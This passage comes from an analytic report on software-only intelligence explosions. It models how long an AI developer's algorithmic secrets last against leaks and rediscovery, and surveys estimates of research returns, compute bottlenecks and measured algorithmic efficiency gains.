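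Even at 32% of the leader's pace, the follower may progress quickly by present standards. If the leader progresses at eight times the ordinary pace, the follower progresses at about two and a half times the ordinary pace. But techniques whose multipliers grow with compute would help the follower less.

#### A secret against a chip advantage

A secret algorithmic improvement can make up for a shortage of chips only at first. A developer with a tenth of its rival's chips and a secret that makes its algorithms ten times as efficient starts with the same effective compute as the rival. It then falls behind because the rival has ten times the resources for research.

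On Davidson and Houlden's median inputs, a secret that makes training 10 times as efficient speeds up further software progress by only about 26%, while 10 times the chips would make it four times as fast. The secret gives the developer many more AI researchers, but it also leaves them fewer improvements to find, and when r is close to 1 these two effects nearly cancel. With r at 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, the same secret would make progress 2.7 times as fast, much closer to the benefit of the chips. These figures are original calculations from their equations.

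A big enough secret could still put the smaller developer ahead for a while. Suppose r is 1, λ is 0.5 and the rival progresses eight times as fast as a pace of 3x a year. A 100x secret would give a developer with a tenth of the rival's chips a tenfold lead in effective compute, which the rival would erase in about four and a half months, by this report's calculation. Unless r is well above 1, the chips would probably matter more than the secret over a longer period. Between developers with similar numbers of chips, a secret's advantage would last much longer.

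### A single theft or a continuing leak

A single theft would do the most damage if the thief had as many chips as the leader. The two would then have the same software and the same research resources, so the leader would lose its whole advantage, and keeping its later work secret would not be enough to regain it.

A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would have to keep stealing software to keep up with the leader's. Suppose it copies all of the leader's software once and learns nothing more from the leader. With the same inputs as before, the leader's software improves 19-fold over the next four months and the follower's about 2.5-fold, which creates a new software gap of 7.4x. After about four and a half months, this gap exceeds the tenfold gap in chips. These figures are again original calculations.

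If techniques keep leaking, the delay before each one reaches the follower limits the gap. By this report's own calculation, at the same fast pace, the leader would be about 2.1x ahead if every technique leaked after a month and about 1.2x ahead if every one leaked after a week. In the four-month example, shortening the delay to a month would cut the lead from 19x to about 2x.

#### A formal model of leaks

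The economist Li Gan models a continuing leak in a paper about agreements between two countries to pause AI development. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the follower two sources of progress:

follower's speed = a + δ × G

If the leader advances at a steady speed v and the follower's own research advances at a slower speed a, the capability gap G between the two countries settles at (v − a)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that leaks to the follower each month. Halving the leak rate therefore doubles the gap.

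In this formula, the effect of automation on the gap also depends on whether leaks speed up along with research. Suppose that automation makes both countries' research eight times as fast. If δ stays the same, the gap becomes eight times as large, but if leaks also become eight times as fast, the gap does not change. This calculation is original to this report, and Gan does not estimate how δ would respond to automation.

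Gan does put a number on better secrecy, measured by how long a follower would take to catch a leader that had stopped. With a constant pace of own research, the time is

months to catch up = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Leaks are fast when the gap is wide and dwindle as it narrows, so the follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research. In Gan's main simulation, the follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up.

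| Change in Gan's simulation | Months to catch a stopped leader |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Growth of the follower's research capacity halves | 13.3 |
| The follower's own research slows by 25% | 13.5 |
| The leak rate halves | 14.9 |

Halving the leak rate thus gains the leader about three months. The changes in the table differ in size, so they do not show that secrecy is more effective than restricting the follower's research. Under the formula, a 10% cut in leaks and a 10% cut in the follower's own research each gain the leader about 0.6 months.

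The estimate depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. Gan takes two from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*: the follower is six months behind, and it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. To fit both, leaks must supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. But a follower that gets only 41% of its progress from leaks could also be six months behind, and it would catch up in 7.6 months. With no leaks, it would take 6 months. The lag between developers is therefore not enough to determine how much of the follower's progress comes from leaks. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the simulation is not of a software-only explosion.

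Other formal race models are even less informative on this point. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a lag before a firm's internal capabilities become observable and start to earn profits, but it focuses mainly on a danger that all the firms' research creates together. No race model appears to estimate the value of algorithmic secrecy from data.

### Independent rediscovery

If a rival would rediscover a technique before it could steal it, preventing theft gains the leader nothing. Suppose a secret would take 12 months on average to leak and 12 months on average for a rival to rediscover, with a constant chance of each in every month. The secret would last six months on average, and stopping all leaks would extend that to 12.

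If both developers automate their research, so that rediscovery takes only a month and a half while leaks remain as slow as before, a secret lasts about 40 days on average. Stopping leaks would add only about five days. If a spy or a hacked account instead passed new techniques to the rival within a week, a secret would last six days on average, and stopping that leak would extend this to 45. The rates in this original calculation are invented, but it shows that security during an intelligence explosion would matter mainly against fast leaks.

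Security would be most valuable before the follower automates its research. Until then, the follower's researchers would rediscover techniques at roughly today's pace, so the leader would lose its secrets mainly through leaks.

### Whether hoarding slows the leader down

The analysis so far assumes that the leader loses nothing by keeping its work secret. In practice, a secretive developer may learn less from others, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows how this lost learning could determine whether progress remains self-sustaining.

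Burtsev compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. The ratio of the first to the second works like the reproduction number of a disease. When it is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, they die away.

Several developers can have a combined ratio above 1 even if each would be below 1 alone. Suppose that two identical developers each have a ratio of 0.8 from their own work, and each also gains 0.3 from the other's. An original calculation with Burtsev's formula puts the combined ratio at 1.1, so the process would amplify itself. If both developers kept their discoveries secret, the ratio would fall to 0.8 and the process would fade. The same would happen if only one did, because it would still benefit from the other's discoveries but would no longer help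 the other make more.

Burtsev also simulates three closed laboratories and three open ones. The open group puts in 20% less research effort, yet its first developer reaches a threshold for broad human-level ability after 9.8 years, compared with 10.4 in the closed group. The open group then takes another 2.8 years to reach a much higher threshold, while the closed group takes 6.1. Burtsev chose all the inputs for illustration, including strong sharing among the open laboratories, so the simulation shows only that open laboratories could advance faster despite putting in less effort.

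Whether the leader keeps its improvements secret would matter most if r for a single company were slightly below 1. A leader with an r of 2 could keep accelerating alone, but one with an r of 0.9 might have to choose between secrecy, which would give it a larger share of slowing progress, and sharing, which would give it a smaller share of accelerating progress.

### Could one developer end up in control?

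Benjamin Hoffman asks a related question in an essay on whether one AI project could outgrow all its rivals. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, assumes that an AI can buy hardware but has to develop its algorithms itself. It therefore divides its effort between improving its own software, S, and earning money for hardware, H. If its intelligence depends on S^α × H^β, the best share of effort to spend on software is

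α / (α + β)

With equal exponents, the AI spends half its effort on its own software and half on earning money. Cheaper hardware does not change the split, and neither do higher earnings. (These exponents are separate from the α and β in Davidson and Houlden's equations.)

Hoffman argues that a single winner is unlikely if developers share their algorithms or license them for a fee, because anyone with enough money could then assemble an AI as good as the best. If they keep their algorithms secret, the leading project could gain a substantial advantage, particularly if it spends most of its effort on private improvements. A software-only explosion is the extreme case, because nobody can buy more chips. Developers then have no reason to spend effort earning money for chips and can put all their effort into software. But Hoffman treats secrecy as either complete or absent. The model has no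 leak rate, so it can't be used to estimate how good a leader's security would have to be.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion in their Forethought paper by asking who owns the inputs. They argue that a software explosion needs only AI chips and algorithms, so the developer with the most chips and the best initial algorithms could go through it faster than anyone else. They think this would most likely happen in the United States, which has most of the compute and most of the leading developers. If the explosion were large enough for the leader to pull very far ahead, power could become concentrated in one country or even one company.

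An intelligence explosion that also needed better chips would spread power more widely. Firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control parts of the semiconductor supply chain, so they would have some influence over the pace of progress. If progress also required many new factories, countries with a strong industrial base, such as China, would be more involved. These firms and countries would not have the same leverage in a software-only explosion, because the leader would already have all the hardware it needed.

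This argument is strongest if the same company has the most chips and the best algorithms. If one company has the most chips and another has the best algorithms, the calculations above favour the one with the chips, at least when r is close to 1. The argument also assumes that the leader can keep its improvements secret. A large explosion would not concentrate power in one company if that company's techniques reached a well-equipped rival every week.

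The leader would have to restrict access to its models as well. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Parker Whitfill imagines that OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. He points out that a fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 without having paid for the research behind the earlier models. The follower would not need to know any of OpenAI's algorithms. Whitfill expects developers to keep their best models for internal use, which would prevent this until they released them. But they would give up revenue from those models, a cost they may not face when keeping algorithms secret.

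An article in Lawfare goes further and argues that acceleration by the leader often helps competitors catch up, because knowledge is hard to contain. Its example is the transformer, which OpenAI used to overtake Google. This is good evidence that a company can lose its lead when its ideas are shared. But Google chose to publish the design, so the example is only weak evidence about a company trying hard to keep its ideas secret.

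Even if a leader kept its secrets, its software advantage would shrink as it approached the effective limit, unless it had converted that advantage into something more durable. RAND researchers model this possibility with competing blocs that differ in their AI technology, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have accumulated. The blocs converge in some scenarios, but in others deployment and reinvestment widen the gap until the followers can no longer catch up through policy changes or market competition. A few months of secrecy could therefore have lasting effects if the leader used them to acquire chips and capital that its rivals could not match later.

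## Statistical estimates of research returns and compute bottlenecks

The size and duration of a leader's advantage depend heavily on r, the returns to research effort. Researchers estimate r by fitting an equation to past data on research effort and efficiency. They use similar methods to ask whether AI labour could make up for a fixed supply of experiment compute. Both estimates concern the speed of progress and are only indirect evidence about the value of secrets.

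### How r is estimated

An estimate of r needs two series of data for the same period: how much research people did on a technology, and how efficient the technology became. The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation in 1995 that connects them:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

A is efficiency, I is research input and θ is a constant. As in the growth models, λ reflects how well researchers work in parallel, and β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calls the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, and this ratio is r.

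If efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input grew by 5.15% a year, which gives an r of about 0.27.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this shortcut with linear regression, maximum likelihood and Bayesian inference. The first two methods estimate the values of λ and β that best fit the data, and they need many observations. Bayesian inference can work with very few. It starts with a broad range of plausible values and narrows it to those that fit the data.

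Erdil and colleagues treat 67 years of US data as equivalent to only about three independent observations for distinguishing λ from β, because research input and productivity rose so closely together. The ratio of λ to β, r, is easier to estimate. If λ is positive, the estimate is 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056. But the researchers could not rule out, at the 5% significance level, that research input had no effect on productivity.

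Computer chess offers better data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, estimate how much each update raises its rating. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into computing time, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of their paper, gives the resulting r as 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1. Each test requires both an idea and computing time, so the return to extra labour alone would probably be lower.

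There are also estimates for four other kinds of software: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solver. Each estimate rests on a single observation, because the only efficiency data were average rates of improvement over several years. All four medians are above 1, but none significantly, and Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result.

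### Estimates for AI research

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the Bayesian method to three fields of AI. They estimated growth in research effort from publication records and took efficiency growth from earlier studies. Their results range from 1.2 to 1.9, and Chan and colleagues rely on them in their review of the evidence on intelligence explosions.

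| Field | Central estimate of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 | Standard error 0.056 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) |
| Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 (90%) |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) |

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. It accounts for statistical uncertainty within the model but not for the possibility that the data measure the wrong thing, which Ho and Whitfill regard as a serious problem.

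Publication records for one field omit useful work from others. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and draw heavily on computer vision research. Publication records also omit any research that companies keep secret. Chan and colleagues point out that these omissions distort r only if the missing research grew at a different rate from the research in the data.

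The efficiency data have their own weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they assumed steady progress, although reasoning models may have sped it up. The data also measure the cost of training a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running the model. Because computing power was growing throughout the period, these estimates need to be lowered for a fixed stock of chips, as in the growth models.

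Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure of research input based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. They put the growth of software efficiency at about 3x a year. Dividing growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, gives three different values of r from their figures:

| What counts as research input (original calculations of r) | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 2.3x | 1.3 |
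| Compute only | 3.7x | 0.85 |
| Both, with two-thirds of the weight on compute | 3.2x | 0.96 |

Estimates of r for the same company over the same period fall above or below 1 depending on what counts as research. The combined figure is probably too low, because OpenAI also drew on academic research, where staff and computing power seem to have grown more slowly. Including that research would lower the estimated growth of inputs and raise r.

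### From r to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^1.40. But ideas also become harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^1.01. Each doubling therefore makes progress 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

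The calculation starts from a recent estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. The pace becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues assume that AI does all the research and that neither compute nor data holds it back. They also assume that r stays constant, though they accept that physical limits must eventually push it below 1. They treat a doubling of training efficiency as a doubling of the research workforce, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

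The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it includes no immediate jump in speed when AI takes over the research. With the eightfold initial speed-up from Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the same nine doublings would take about two months.

The λ value of 1.40 is harder to defend. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but duplicated work should keep the speedup below twofold. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that values above 1 are unrealistic and hope that the ratio of λ to β is still roughly right, even if the data don't allow separate estimates of the two.

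Chan and colleagues' timing depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. If the ratio stays the same but λ is 0.6, Davidson and Houlden's median, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, according to a calculation made for this report. A tenfold speed-up then takes about three years instead of one and a half, and requires software to become about a million times as efficient instead of about 500 times. The 1.5-year figure therefore doesn't follow from an r of 1.2 to 1.9 alone.

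### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

The main objection to the tenfold speed-up is that a larger AI workforce would still need to run experiments. Ho and Whitfill raise this objection against their own estimates. In OpenAI's 2024 budget, research compute cost $1 billion and salaries $700 million, so compute made up 59% of the two combined. A broader calculation that adjusts for research staff and stock paid to employees gives about 75%. They settle on two-thirds for compute's share.

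If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1 and only labour grows, the growth rate of research input equals labour's growth rate multiplied by its share of spending. With a share of one-third, Ho and Whitfill would divide every estimate of r by three. This cuts the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and that for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42. The same correction would reverse Chan and colleagues' result by lowering λ to 0.47, well below β, so each doubling would take about 46% longer than the last.

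Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes a deduction for fixed experiment compute, because their simulation for Forethought holds that compute constant. Dividing the median by three would deduct for fixed compute a second time.

An elasticity of 1 is itself only a convenient assumption. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what an explosion would require at other values. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

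| Elasticity of substitution between labour and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labour's share is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

When the elasticity is below 1, the supply of experiment compute caps research input, however many AI researchers the company runs. Progress could keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

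#### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity from how companies responded to changing prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company will buy much more compute per researcher if it can easily replace researchers with compute, but will hardly change the mix if it needs the two in fixed proportions.

The paper's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It reports 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years it lists add up to 25. Headcounts come from a business database, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. Wages come from financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites.

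With raw compute as the research input, the elasticity is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value, AI labour could easily make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu also replace raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, defined as its research compute divided by the compute used to train its models. The elasticity then falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

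The answer reverses because compute got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. If the price of compute falls to a tenth and the largest training run becomes 100 times as big, an experiment at a tenth of the scale of that run costs ten times as much as before. Over the period, companies spent a rising share of their budgets on compute. If research depends on raw compute, they were buying more of it as it became cheaper, which is what we would expect if compute could replace labour. But if research depends on near-frontier experiments, companies were spending more on them even though their price had risen faster than wages, as we would expect if nothing could replace them.

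Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute for most companies and years. A press report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes a fixed number of near-frontier experiments. It also puts the same training compute data on both sides of the second equation, so the near-zero result reflects how headcounts moved with prices and provides no independent evidence of how many experiments companies ran.

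The high estimate has a different problem. If raw compute were the right measure, the elasticity should have stayed roughly the same after accounting for the size of training runs, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. The paper remains useful because it identifies that the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs.

#### Better algorithms and smaller experiments

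Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to let a company do more with a fixed stock of chips. Those gains would relieve a shortage of raw compute but not a shortage of near-frontier experiments as Whitfill and Wu define them, because better algorithms improve research and frontier training in the same proportion. The company could train a better model with its chips, but testing ideas at that model's scale would still take the same share of them.

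Learning more from small experiments would help in either case. If researchers could trust tests at a thousandth of frontier scale, they could run 1,000 of them with the compute needed for one frontier-scale test. A fixed advantage of this kind would not change the elasticity, since human researchers already benefit from it. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating from small tests, their labour alone would, in effect, increase the number of experiments they could run.

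Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on extrapolation mixed. Training experiments that test techniques at different scales provide more direct evidence than company budgets do.

### How soon a bottleneck would take effect

Erdil and Barnett allow one order of magnitude before acceleration ends. The general argument for such an early end is that labour and experiments depend on each other, so progress can speed up only until compute for experiments becomes scarce. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes an Epoch AI post that makes this argument but concedes that its authors know of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

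Davidson considers a case equivalent to an elasticity of 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then make today's software progress only about 30 times as fast. The ceiling is extremely sensitive to the elasticity. The following original calculations use the same standard formula and give labour and compute equal weight, which closely reproduces Davidson's figure:

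| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible speed-up from unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 0.6 | 3x |
| 0.7 | 5x |
| 0.83 | about 30x |
| 0.9 | about 500x |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

Tadepalli notes that models of AI-driven growth usually set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy. If experiment compute were equally hard to replace, full automation could make software progress only about two to four times as fast.

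With a ceiling of 30x, by contrast, a company could initially make a year's worth of software progress in 12 days. How long it could keep up that pace would depend on β. An original calculation with Chan and colleagues' β of 1.01 shows the pace falling from 30x to 3x by the time training efficiency has improved tenfold, which is close to what Erdil and Barnett expect. With Davidson and Houlden's median β, converted to the same units, the pace would still be about 9x at that point. So they disagree about how quickly ideas get harder to find as well as how easily labour replaces experiments.

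The history of AI research counts against a low elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. The ratio of compute to labour has changed by orders of magnitude, so if they were poor substitutes, one of them should already have become a severe bottleneck, and there is little sign of that. This argument is stronger against a strict limit from raw compute than against a limit from near-frontier experiments. Davidson observes that the number of these experiments has not risen with compute, because the largest training runs have grown as well. Past data are therefore little guide to what would happen if that number changed.

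Davidson lowers r by a quarter to account for fixed experiment compute, while Ho and Whitfill's calculation implies lowering it by two-thirds. Davidson's reduction is smaller partly because improvements made after the main training run don't need near-frontier experiments, and partly because he makes a separate deduction for the lack of new hardware scales. The difference is still large enough to determine whether r ends up above 1.

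A shortage of compute for experiments would slow the leading company, but it could also make the company's secrets more valuable and longer-lasting. If a technique took hundreds of near-frontier experiments to find, a rival with few chips couldn't rediscover it by running more AI researchers. Stealing the technique would therefore help that rival far more than it would if ideas were the scarce input.

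### Beyond the range of past data

All these estimates describe research by people. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to research labour before 2025. They consider 2024 a borderline case, and leaving it out doesn't change the general pattern of their results. Even a perfect estimate for human researchers might not apply to AI systems, which could be much better or worse than people at choosing which experiments to run.

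The size of the workforce requires a larger extrapolation. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, while Chan and colleagues' central estimate for an automated workforce is 20 million. For a company with 2,000 researchers, that is a 10,000-fold increase. This would take about 11 years at the rate OpenAI's staff has recently grown, 2.3x a year, but automation could achieve it almost at once. We can't tell from a decade of data on four companies how research would respond to such a large and sudden increase.

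Economists have mostly tested Jones's equation on growth of a few percent a year. Taken literally, it implies that an unlimited workforce could make unlimited progress immediately. But some experiments must finish before researchers can design the next ones, and hardware speed is limited. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the current level of software limits how much extra research effort can achieve at any moment. His model is more realistic, but Ho and Whitfill note that it is harder to estimate.

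Training data could become another bottleneck. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI systems can generate their own training data where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. This is partly true of AI research, since an AI system can change a training method and measure the result. It may work less well in biology and other fields that depend on slow or costly physical tests. A software-only explosion might therefore produce AI systems that excel at AI research long before it produces systems equally good at biology.

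Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues report theoretical work by Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes this obstacle, but that work covers hardware and software together. There are no good data on which tasks would remain unautomated or how much they would slow the rest of the research.

Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of historical data. They suggest giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and comparing how many useful techniques each group finds. This would directly test whether labour can replace compute, without guesses about wages or chip prices. The experiment would be expensive at frontier scale, where the disagreement matters most, and only a few companies have enough chips to run it. Those companies also know how they divide their research spending between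 people, experiments and AI researchers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring them to report this.

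## Measurements and experiments on the size of algorithmic gains

Every estimate of r requires a figure for how fast software has improved, and published figures range from about 3x to 20x a year. Researchers get these figures by comparing models from different years. They also train small models with and without particular techniques to find out where the gains came from. Both kinds of evidence mainly concern the speed of progress, but they also help show how long a secret stays valuable and which rivals could use it.

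### Yearly rates of improvement

The usual baseline is still the 3x a year that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated in 2024. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who co-wrote the paper, has since compared that figure with three estimates from 2025: one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, one by Aaron Scher, and a newer one of his own.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Range | Months for the required compute to fall tenfold (original calculations) |
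|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | 25 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3x | 2x to 40x | 25 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6x | 2x to 50x | 15 |
| Scher | 16x | 2x to 200x | 10 |

The central figures differ fivefold, but the ranges overlap so much that the estimates barely conflict. The estimates also depend heavily on the method used. Ho's 2025 paper gets 6x from its main method and 10x and 20x from two others.

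One way to measure algorithmic gains is to pick a level of ability and track how fast the training compute needed to reach it falls. Few models have similar ability, so a single pair can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million-fold a year, and Ho doubts that the comparison reflects real software progress.

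The alternative is to fit one equation to many models, but the result then depends on the equation's assumptions. The 2024 estimate assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower than estimated. The assumption is a particular problem for studying secret improvements, because it rules out one company having better techniques than another.

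Neither method captures post-training well, since developers rarely publish how much compute they use for it. Ho and a co-author estimated that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained the equivalent of about 10x more training compute on maths and science tests. Across all training, Ho estimates software progress at about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. A secret algorithmic improvement equivalent to 10x more compute would be equal to 40 months of software progress at 2x a year, or seven months at 50x a year.

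Ho expects that replacing a yearly rate of 3x with 10x would raise estimates of r several-fold. The increase would probably be smaller, because r depends on the logarithm of that rate. If the figures for research effort stay the same, r would roughly double.

### Reaching an old level and reaching a new one

Better software lets a developer reach a new level of ability with the compute it has, or reach an existing level with less compute. The two gains are equal if a technique saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In practice, the compute needed to reach an existing level can fall much faster than the frontier advances, because developers who are catching up can learn from a model that already exists.

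They do this most directly through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of BERT, an early language model, using about 3% of the training compute. That looks like a gain of more than 30x, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation also doesn't help a company at the frontier, which has no better model to copy. And it can't fully explain the high yearly rates, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

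The rate of catch-up determines how long a secret keeps its owner the only company with an ability. Suppose a leader uses a 10x secret to train the first model that can do some valuable job. A rival with the same chips but without the secret could match that model after 25 months of progress at 3x a year, or 10 months at Scher's 16x. The leader may well still be ahead by then with a better model, but other companies will also have a model that can do that job.

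Part of this catch-up depends on access to the leader's models. If the leader kept its best models for internal use, rivals couldn't distil them, and the cost of matching them would probably fall more slowly. So the high catch-up rates measured today may overstate how quickly secrets would lose their value during a software-only intelligence explosion.

### Where the gains came from

Ho finds a rate as high as 10x a year puzzling. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are fairly similar. Either many small changes have added up to an enormous gain, or something else explains most of it.

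Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the source of the gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained a small Transformer and changed one component at a time:

- the activation function, which shapes the output of each artificial neuron
- the method of encoding word order
- normalisation, which keeps the network's internal values within a workable range
- the schedule for the size of training steps
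- the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the model's weights

None of these changes gave as much as a 2x gain. Together, they gave 7.9x, including the switch to the Transformer from the older LSTM design (which reads text one word at a time). Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, so the techniques overlap considerably.

#### A gain that grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the two designs at a range of sizes. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million weights and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million, which is tiny by current standards. In each case the loss, a measure of the model's errors in predicting text, fell towards a floor as training compute C increased:

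Transformer: loss above the floor ∝ C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss above the floor ∝ C^(−0.067)

By this report's own calculation from the fitted slopes, an LSTM needs compute proportional to a Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39, to match it. The Transformer's multiplier is therefore proportional to its compute raised to the power 0.39, so it becomes about 2.4 times as large with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the multiplier was 7.9x at an easy target and 29x at a harder one.

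Extending these curves to the training runs of 2023, which used about 10^22 operations, gives the following breakdown.

| Change between 2012 and 2023 | Multiplier at 2023 scale | Does the multiplier grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer | 352x | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7x | Yes |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x | They assume not |
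| Total | about 3,360x | |

The second row shows the gain from a correction that DeepMind researchers made in 2022. OpenAI researchers had earlier advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, but the DeepMind researchers advised increasing model size and data equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from published formulas instead of measuring it, and they don't know how many developers had followed the old advice.

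The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of that progress would not have appeared without larger training runs. For a training run of 10^16 operations, the gain over the period might be only about 20x, which is less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

#### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of the scale in the table, so a small error in the slopes would change the total a lot. Changing the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction gives totals of 485x and 35,860x, even with both curves fixed to the measured results at 10^16 operations. A well-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years tuning large Transformers and almost no time tuning large LSTMs.

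The table could also understate how much of the progress comes from scale-dependent techniques. Its last row includes a 2x gain, borrowed from other studies, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies with larger figures, 7x at 10^22 operations and 20x at 10^20. Both found that the gain increases with scale.

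The total of 3,360x is equivalent to 2.1x a year. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies about 22,000x over the same years, or 2.8x a year. Better data, minor techniques and errors in the slopes could all help explain the 6.5x difference between the totals.

Scale dependence also makes any yearly rate of efficiency improvement depend on the algorithm used as the baseline. Suppose a company invents nothing new and trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute. Its efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a constant 2x relative to an ordinary Transformer if the mixture-of-experts gain is the same at every scale.

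### Techniques that help only large models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested whether the gains from algorithmic techniques depend on scale. They first sorted the techniques into those that should help at any scale and those that should help mainly at large scale. They then trained two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights, adding one technique at a time. They ran each model for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps each needed to reach the same loss.

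| Technique | What it changes | Expected to help | Multiplier, smaller model | Multiplier, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps internal values in range | At any scale | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode word order | At any scale | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | Reduces memory transfers on the chip | At any scale | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| All three together | | At any scale | 3.48x | 1.80x |
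| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model runs | At large scale | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Compares each word with fewer others | At large scale | 0.52x | 0.96x |

A multiplier below 1 means the technique made training less efficient. The last two techniques were harmful in the smaller model and had almost no effect in the larger one, which fits the prediction. But the combined gain from the first three fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. Sanderson and colleagues treat these techniques as useful at every scale, but their results raise the possibility that the benefit fades as models grow.

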